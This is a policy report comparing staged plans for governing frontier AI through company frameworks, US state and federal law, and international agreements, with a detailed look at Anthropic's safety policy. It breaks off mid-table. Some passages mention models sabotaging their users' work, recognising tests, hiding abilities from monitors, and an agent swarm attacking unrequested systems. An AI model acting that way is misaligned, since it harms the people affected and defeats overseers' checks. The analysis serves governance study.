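# Governing large language models through company policy, national law and international agreement, and the role of consensus

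## What are the three levels, and what does staging them mean?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text, and often from images and computer code too. People use LLMs to answer questions and write programs. They also use them as agents, which plan a task, use software tools and carry out many steps with little human help. The company that trains a model is its developer. The term excludes the many firms that build products on a model they did not train.

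Much of the debate about governing LLMs concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Lawmakers need a way to decide which models count. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. A training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in late 2024, according to *National Governance*, a chapter of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The European Commission can also put a smaller model in that class, for instance because it has very many users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, instead defines frontier AI by what the systems can do. It sets no compute figure because the boundary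 moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions that a model gets. Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute, which is only a rough indicator, but compute is easy to check, whereas somebody has to run the tests and people can dispute the results.

Suppose a developer's testers find that its newly trained model can break into computer networks better than most professionals. The developer has to decide whether to release it, and with which safeguards. For a while, nobody outside the company may know about this decision. The developer's national government may have no legal way to step in, even though the country's hospitals and banks will suffer if the company decides badly. Other countries face the same risk, and their governments have even less power over the developer. If somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make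 up the model), copies can easily reach any country. Political scientists call such effects externalities, or spillovers. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel governance*, use the term for any case where a policy in one jurisdiction affects another.

### Company, state and world

The corporate level consists of the rules that a developer sets for itself. The most important is usually a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Martinet, Grey and Cizem, in *Governance*, a newer draft chapter for the same textbook, argue that this level has the advantages of speed and knowledge. A developer sees new capabilities before anyone else and can change its training methods at once, while a regulator might need months or years. But developers compete, so a company that slows down for safety puts itself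 at a disadvantage, and no electorate has authorised any of them to decide for everyone else.

The national level consists of statutes, regulators and courts. A government can compel a developer to act and punish it for refusing, and an elected government can claim to do so on behalf of the people affected. Many governments have done little with this power so far. The World Internet Conference examined public information about 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, compliance checking and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These figures may understate readiness somewhat, because public documents may not cover everything a government does.

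The global level covers treaties, declarations, United Nations bodies and cooperation between national agencies, such as the network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) that began in 2024. CeSIA's *International Governance* gives the usual argument for governing at this level. No country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in one place leave developers elsewhere free to build dangerous systems, and each government hesitates to be strict alone for fear of falling behind. But Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that most international institutions lack the enforcement powers to constrain states and companies, and that the UN generally cannot override sovereign governments on technology. Early hopes for a single world body for AI, modelled on the agencies for aviation or nuclear energy, faded quickly. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024),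 a Washington think tank, reported that many people instead expected overlapping institutions, each responsible for particular uses or effects of AI.

US states and the European Union both fit this scheme badly. In a federation, as Hooghe and colleagues define it, neither the centre nor the regions can change the system alone. California therefore makes law in its own right, although Congress can displace much of that law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes states as increasingly important makers of AI policy, with "national ripple effects", and calls for state policy to leave room for federal action. The EU is harder to place. Its member states created it by treaty and may leave it, and some scholars class it as a confederation. *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) lists the EU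 beside the UN at the international level, while CeSIA treats the EU's AI Act as national governance.

It is more useful to count both as national, because both have public authorities that can bind a developer directly, and that is what matters to the developer. The EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and order corrections, and fines under the AI Act reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No UN body has comparable powers. The drawback is that some of the sharpest conflicts between governments, such as those between a US state and Congress, then fall within one level.

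### Layers and stages

Governance is layered when company, national and global rules apply at the same time, each with its own tasks and none replacing the others. A developer that offers a frontier model in Europe follows its own safety framework and must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents under the AI Act. Meanwhile, government institutes in several countries compare their methods for testing such models.

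Governance is staged when someone plans the order in which rules are made, so that rules at one level prepare the way for rules at the next. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an example. Developers first made voluntary commitments to the White House. California, New York and Illinois then passed frontier safety laws with similar requirements. OpenAI now wants Congress to turn the common core of those laws into a national framework, a sequence it calls "reverse federalism". Other proposals follow different sequences, some of which begin with an international agreement. OpenAI has an interest in the order it prefers, because it would have to obey whatever Congress passed and one national rulebook would suit it better than many state ones.

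Layering describes which rules apply at a given moment, and staging describes how those rules came to apply, or how somebody hopes they will. A staged plan may or may not end in layers. Under OpenAI's proposal, the state frontier safety laws would serve as models for a federal law that would then replace them, so the plan would add a federal layer and remove the state one.

Layers can also accumulate without anyone planning them. Martinet and colleagues describe a process in which weak self-governance by companies creates pressure for national law, and national laws that diverge too far create demand for international coordination. They add that dangerous gaps can open during the transitions. Their account seems right about where demand comes from, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because demand alone does not create institutions. Chatham House finds that no international body has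 yet made substantial progress on global AI governance, though the need has been plain for years.

### Binding law and soft law

Binding law, or hard law, creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Soft law is anything meant to guide conduct without legal force. Pöhler and colleagues include technical standards, professional codes, best practices and insurance policies. Legislators work more slowly than developers, a mismatch that scholars call the pacing problem. Soft law is appealing because a company or standards body can revise a guideline far sooner than a parliament can amend a statute.

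Pöhler and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Wallach and Gary Marchant, say that soft law has two weaknesses. Nobody can enforce it directly, and nobody coordinates the many bodies that write it. Insurers, research funders and publishers can provide some indirect enforcement, for example when an insurer refuses to cover a firm that ignores a standard. This might not work well for a few very rich developers, because they depend less on any one insurer or funder than a small firm does.

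Soft law is found mainly at the company and global levels, and binding law mainly at the state level, but there are exceptions. A treaty binds the states that join it, and governments issue plenty of voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, publishes a framework for managing AI risks that no company has to follow.

### How one level reaches another

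Rules at different levels connect in several ways, and four of them have names worth knowing.

Codification turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Developers wrote safety frameworks before any statute required them. OpenAI now wants Congress to require developers to publish such frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo a yearly independent audit, in which outsiders check whether a developer's safety measures exist and work.

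Delegation leaves the details of a legal duty to someone other than the legislature. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. CeSIA points out that this leaves open what level is adequate, where the infrastructure ends, and what evidence would prove that a developer had protected it. A separate code of practice fills in the details of such duties. Developers need not sign the code, but following it gives them a practical way to show that they comply with the Act. The code is therefore soft law backed by a binding statute, which makes it much harder to ignore than an ordinary set of principles.

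Preemption displaces state or local law in favour of a higher government's law, and how much it displaces depends on the wording. OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws that address the same frontier safety risks as the federal framework, but to leave states free to legislate on electricity, the environment, AI education and the protection of young people. Whether a state law is preempted can then depend on whether the risks it addresses count as "the same".

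Recognition means that one authority accepts a check that another has already made. OpenAI's proposal includes a modest form of this, common standards that would let audits work across jurisdictions. Jurisdictional certification, which CeSIA presents as a model for international agreements, is more ambitious. It would certify a country's whole system of rules and enforcement, and countries that met the standard would be rewarded with access to other countries' markets.

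A government's rules can also shape what happens outside its borders without any legal link or the consent of anyone there. Companies often find it cheaper to apply EU rules everywhere than to keep a separate version of a product for Europe, and other governments sometimes copy EU laws. Scholars call both patterns the Brussels effect.

### Where the three-level picture comes from

The idea of governing at several levels is older than LLMs. Political scientists developed the term "multi-level governance" in the early 1990s to describe how the EU ran its structural policy, which directs money to poorer regions. EU institutions, national governments, regions and towns all took part, in what Gary Marks called "continuous negotiation among nested governments". Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, later distinguished two designs. In the first, a few general-purpose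 governments nest inside each other, as a county sits inside a state and a state inside a country. In the second, many task-specific bodies overlap, and each handles a single problem for as long as the problem lasts. Their example of the second is public transport around San Francisco in the late 1970s, which was run by seven overlapping authorities and, according to the scholar who studied it, run well. The global institutions for AI that Carnegie describes look much more like the San Francisco arrangement than like a world government, and the example suggests that overlapping bodies can work.

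The theory also includes a rule that each decision should be made at the level whose territory contains its effects. Waste collection is therefore a local matter, while global warming is a planetary one. Large jurisdictions save money through scale, but they do harm when they force one policy on places with different conditions or wishes. Hooghe and colleagues add a second force besides efficiency, which is the wish of distinct communities to rule themselves even at some economic cost.

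These ideas apply fairly well to the choice between national and global rules for AI, but poorly to the choice between a company and a state. Hooghe and Marks define governance as "binding decision making in the public sphere", which excludes a developer's own policies. A developer is also not contained within a country the way a county is, because one release decision in San Francisco can reach users in most of the world on the same day. Writers on AI who refer to a corporate level use a broader idea of governance that includes networks of firms, professions and civic groups as well as governments.

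Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, use that broader idea. Their levels are governments, corporations and citizens, connected by trust. They divide trust into three parts, taken from research on relations between people. Competence covers safety, robustness and the ability to explain a system's decisions, integrity covers fairness, privacy and transparency, and benevolence covers human autonomy and the good of society. Corporations do most of the work of governance in this account, but what they do depends on government policy and public demand. Choung and colleagues call it unrealistic and even unfair to rely on citizens alone to govern a technology that few of them understand. The framework sorts the problem, but the chapter does not test whether more trust produces better conduct. It also treats national and international governance together,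 which leaves unclear what happens when two governments disagree.

In *Governance*, the introduction to the *AI Safety Atlas* textbook's 2024 chapter, Martinet separates corporate, national and international layers of responsibility. Citizens have no level of their own and appear mainly as the people in whose name governments act. This division suits frontier models, since a few companies and governments make most of the decisions about them, and it best fits questions of staging.

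The number of levels is a choice, and other schemes use more than three. Pöhler and colleagues count six, from the individual engineer through the project team, the company and its industry to national and international bodies. In their scheme, enforcement passes down through the levels and participation passes up. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes a scheme that sorts policy instruments by how abstract they are and grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. These finer schemes are better for finding a particular standard or committee, but less useful for working out who should decide first.

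The word "consensus" appears throughout this literature with several meanings. OpenAI uses it for the similarity between three state laws, while other writers mean agreement among scientists about the evidence or among governments about what to do. The differences matter later because a rule can have consensus in one sense but not another.

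## Which level should come first?

Proposals for building AI rules in stages differ on where to begin. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, begins with companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, begins with US states. Some forecasters think only a deal between the United States and China can work, and one academic group would begin with small experiments. Any such plan needs something to move it from one stage to the next, and somebody can usually block that move. Most of these plans depend on a legislature or a foreign government that may refuse, so it also matters what protects the public if the next stage never comes.

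### Starting with companies

The company-first route is older than Amodei's plan. It grew out of if-then commitments, in which a developer specifies a dangerous capability and the safeguard it would require. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until certain protections work. Supporters hoped companies would try out such promises and lawmakers would later turn the successful ones into regulation.

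Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a similar order for legislation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might well have burdened developers and still missed the dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any critical incidents. Once the risks became clear, legislators could use that evidence to write stricter and better-targeted rules.

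Amodei thinks this point has come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed the people who defend banks and infrastructure. He now wants AI regulated like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block a model's release. If AI later resembles nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects it to need even tougher rules.

This process depends on evidence of danger, but nobody fixed in advance how much evidence would be enough, and developers hold most of it. If Congress does nothing, the binding stage will not happen, and the public will have little beyond the disclosure laws. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that the early measures are already at least a year behind the technology. If legislators start work only after the evidence appears, binding rules may therefore come too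 late. They could avoid much of this delay by passing a duty in advance that applies automatically once a model crosses a threshold, though they would have to choose the threshold while the risks were still unclear.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm this, but he does not want to halt training.

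His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
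3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei adds that the steps need not come in order and that some may be much harder than others. The numbering mostly reflects how many parties have to agree. One company can take the first step alone, while the third requires the Chinese government's agreement. The one real dependency is that a promise to slow down means little unless somebody can check it, which the embedded evaluators are supposed to do.

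Amodei names no condition for moving from one step to the next, such as a number of companies that must first admit evaluators. Any large developer can stay out of the first two steps, Washington can withhold the legal support that the second needs, and either Washington or Beijing can refuse the third. Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public within a day, while the two governments declined. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). If the plan ended after the first step, evaluators could watch and report but could not stop anything.

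In November Amodei turned to the national level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes five principles for a US law:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
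- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. For a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

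Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a law because a single frontier developer that behaves badly can endanger everybody, even if most behave well. Anthropic has adopted some of the measures early and has also delayed training its next model, but it cannot impose the measures on anyone else.

A president can veto such a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Supporters would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction led to and may cooperate.

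### Should a leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to the whole approach. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay. In Karpf's view, every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise any that get in its way.

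Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors to be there, and that banks take them seriously because large fines may follow. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If Anthropic's backers pay them as well as Anthropic pays its own engineers, they depend on the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, many will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

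Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases, and the September plan included a call for governments to make the first step compulsory. The narrower charge, that a leading company is helping to design its own regulator, is harder to answer. A compulsory scheme would give evaluators the legal backing that Karpf finds missing. But it would not by itself settle who chooses and pays them, and a poor arrangement could repeat the Arthur Andersen problem.

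Amodei defends acting first by describing a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure pushes its rivals to copy it. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that being ahead gives a company more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that a company that is not in the lead can still raise others' standards, though less strongly.

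*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses that footnote to argue that setting an example is a weaker reason for staying in front if a company can improve its rivals from second place. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thinks that Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low and that getting others to match it would therefore not be worth the extra speed.

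The hiring story is Amodei's own account, and it includes no count of the practices that spread or failed to spread. Even taken at face value, it covers only practices that recruits can see and that a rival can copy without losing much. A lab that slows down loses a lot, and a rival gains by not doing the same. Anthropic seems to accept this. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on the September essay, reports the company's earlier statement that a pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A leading company can reasonably go first in testing, disclosure and outside access, but the race to the top gives little reason to expect that others would follow if it slowed development.

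### Starting with US states

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" begins with state legislatures passing matching laws, which then lead to a federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, adds that the state laws can work as a national standard before Congress votes, because large states take part. The United States would later use the federal law as the basis for an international framework. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and main political strategist.

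Lehane wants the state laws to share a core of safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added the audits. He asks states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts and warns against "policy creep".

OpenAI now wants to begin with the states, but in March 2025 it proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Congress passed no such law. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the state campaign as a backup plan for a deadlocked Congress, and Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) calls it a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. The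 federal route remains open, however. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president helps to fund a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited money, which is trying to override state AI laws. OpenAI's choice of which level comes first therefore seems to rest partly on its judgement of which legislature is likely to act, and on what terms.

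OpenAI's position has become stricter as models have improved. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills in September, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support. He also promised to build voluntary industry standards immediately, with or without government help. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported just before the midterm elections that OpenAI was preparing proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems.

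According to Politico, OpenAI is seeking a "critical mass" of states, which is the closest thing in the plan to a trigger, but the plan does not give a number. Three large states have acted and Congress has still not passed a federal law, so similar state laws do not seem to be enough on their own. A wish to replace many rulebooks with one could move Congress to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft in June 2026 that would displace state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For the last stage, Lehane points to Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would give its members access to the technology if they follow the rules. Other governments would have a reason to join, but they would be there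 more as customers of American companies than to help write the rules.

If reverse federalism stalls, the state laws stay in force and courts can enforce them, which gives it an advantage over the company-first plan. However, these laws focus on disclosure and audits, and the elements Lehane lists do not include a power to stop a dangerous release.

Under the federal stage that OpenAI proposes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Evaluation would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI does not define how much is enough. An underfunded agency could therefore delay compulsory evaluation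 and later, by missing deadlines, allow models to be released unexamined.

Amodei and OpenAI both want a federal law, but OpenAI wants it to preempt state laws that cover the same risks. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A mistake in the federal law would be hard to fix under OpenAI's plan until Congress acted again. Amodei's plan would let states respond sooner, but developers would have to deal with more differences between states.

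### Starting with an international agreement

People who would start at the global level think that neither a company nor a country can slow a race by itself. Anthropic has conceded that a company can't. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that a country can't either. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, believes that many years of slowdown are needed before anyone can build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, with high confidence that it is safe. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. If the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it before the safety work was done.

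Amodei's proposed waiting period alone would probably gain far less time than the many years Lifland wants. In the group's forecasting model, a period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own assumptions about how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Even if they are off by a factor of three, the delay would be months or a year or so.

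Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the offer of an international slowdown deal is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach that deal. So even this plan starts with a national decision, one more drastic than anything Amodei or OpenAI has asked of Congress.

Either government can block the plan, the United States by never pausing or China by refusing a deal. If talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, Lifland says the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and meanwhile try to slow China down. This condition would be hard to apply, because officials would have to judge another government's intentions while companies losing money during the pause pressed them to decide early. Of all the plans' first stages, the pause would protect the public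 best while it lasted, but it is also the one a government is least likely to take.

Amodei rejects the pause and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a paper on US and Chinese leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that their main task is to avoid wasting their large lead in computing power. On this view, democracies should agree among themselves before making any wider deal, while controls on chip exports protect their lead.

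The Toda Peace Institute replies that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification, drawing on experience from arms control, before the next major leap in capability. Eventually, a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This proposal gives more weight to countries outside the race than the others do. But nobody can predict when the next leap will come, and the developers' home governments would have to grant the new body powers that no UN agency holds over AI today.

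The dispute about order rests on a technical disagreement about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. If so, the democracies might be able to use part of their lead to work on safety and negotiate with China later. If Lifland is right that safety requires many years, agreements among companies and democracies cannot gain enough time, and a plan that leaves China until last postpones the decisive step. Nobody has measured how much time is needed, and the two men also disagree about how much AI can speed up safety research.

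### Starting with experiments

In *Global AI Governance*, Zhong, Do and colleagues (2025) propose a five-phase sequence that begins with trials. One of their experts described a chicken-and-egg problem in global governance: should institutions come first and guide practice, or should practice come first and shape the institutions? Their sequence mostly puts practice first.

In the first phase, foundation building, lawyers design regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try a technology under supervision with some rules relaxed. Non-governmental organisations hold discussions across cultures about values, and specialists in human-computer interaction survey what the public knows and wants. The second phase tests these ideas in regional pilots and user experiments. In the third, collaborative optimisation, the participants negotiate over conflicts of interest, including those between rich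 and poor countries, and lawyers turn the results into international norms. The fourth phase, global adaptation, fits the norms to local conditions, and the fifth, continuous evolution, keeps revising them.

The framework is based on the views of only three experts, one each from law, an NGO in the Global South and human-computer interaction. They gave 20-minute talks at the United Nations Science Summit and then joined a 30-minute discussion. The researchers coded the transcripts for themes and built the phases from the points the speakers had in common. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalise.

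Zhong and colleagues give no measurable condition for when a phase ends. They describe the transitions only in words and leave "quantitative maturity metrics" to future work. They also don't identify who can block the process, although a sandbox needs a regulator's permission and an international norm needs governments to accept it. If the sequence stalled in the second phase, the public would have only the results of some pilots and whatever law already applied. The method best suits uses such as AI in public services, where a regional pilot can reveal unfair treatment before the system spreads. It suits frontier models less well, because the worst harm might come from a single release or from an unreleased model.

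### What five companies want from government

All of these sequences need the large developers to cooperate or at least comply. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of five of these developers in early November.

| Company | Checks on a new model | Division of work between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a release | Federal law displaces state law only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal; possible treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement |
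| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the central testing body | State laws lead to a national standard; the federal government handles national security and highly technical reviews |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Seems to defer to federal authority on national security; no explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models, and also the data centres that train them | Its president criticises the current patchwork of rules |
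| Meta | No review before release; companies share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training | Cooperation between US developers and the US government; nothing on international cooperation |

The comparison draws on essays and policy papers, which show what a company asks for in public and may differ from what its lobbyists say in private. Microsoft's main document dates from 2023, before most of the events that changed the other companies' positions. Pielemeier and colleagues find that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but OpenAI said in its June blueprint that CAISI should not have this power.

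Only Anthropic and Microsoft would clearly let a public authority refuse permission for a model. Every company except Meta, which does not mention external audits, supports some form of outside testing or audit. A staged plan that began with audits would therefore meet less resistance from developers than one that began with limits on speed, whichever level of government went first.

The most consequential disagreement among the five companies, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, is over whether to slow or stop frontier development. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month." Amodei's own reasoning about defection implies that one company with this view is enough to defeat a voluntary slowdown, even if the other four keep to it.

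## How far can a company's own policy bind it?

A developer that promises restraint usually does so in a safety framework. The developer writes the framework, tests its own models against it, decides what the results mean and can later rewrite it. The framework can still change what the company does, because staff, directors and sometimes outsiders can hold managers to it. It is harder to keep to when rivals make no similar promise.

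### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example because it specifies who decides at each point. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and on 2 December 2026 it listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

The company first names the capabilities it fears. A model might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones. AI systems that people rely on heavily might sabotage their work and make a later catastrophe more likely. Models might also automate research, especially AI research, which would bring the other dangers sooner.

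Anthropic describes the threshold for each capability in words rather than as a test score. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential. The threshold for AI research is more exact. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to double, and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, Anthropic would look for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) within a year.

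Staff then test the model. Anthropic used to fix the tests in advance, but stopped in October 2024. Fixed tests could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now build an argument from all the evidence. This is probably better science, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because they cannot point to a failed test. Anthropic concedes that two developers might disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

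Crossing a threshold calls for safeguards. For known weapons, these include filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, access checks for trusted users exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, such as suspicious behavior by an employee or a model.

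Alongside its own plans, Anthropic lists recommendations for the whole industry, which often set a higher standard. For instance, it says that once AI research is largely automated, developers should have security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to resist most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to meet these industry-wide standards alone.

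Anthropic sets out the decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from rival models, the board and the trust must approve the decision. This precaution is sensible because every company in a race can make that claim.

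Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one such document. It builds its case about misaligned models on a chain of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

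Several rules make it hard for managers to break the policy quietly. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, outsiders check whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. These rules give little protection against changes the company makes openly to the policy.

### The promise that changed

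Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The October 2024 rewrite kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

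Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

The present policy contains narrower promises to delay, which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it promises to hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it promises to match them before proceeding. Neither promise applies in a close race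 with one careless rival, which is probably when the public would most want a firm promise. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to the company.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises.

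The defence is correct about the text. But people who took a job at Anthropic or argued for light regulation because of the pause promise were relying on something the board could remove. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic followed its procedures would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a careful company fears a careless one

A simple game shows the problem behind Anthropic's reasoning. Two firms each choose whether to develop a model carefully or rush. The illustrative numbers represent how well each firm does.

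| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3 each | Firm gets 1, rival gets 4 |
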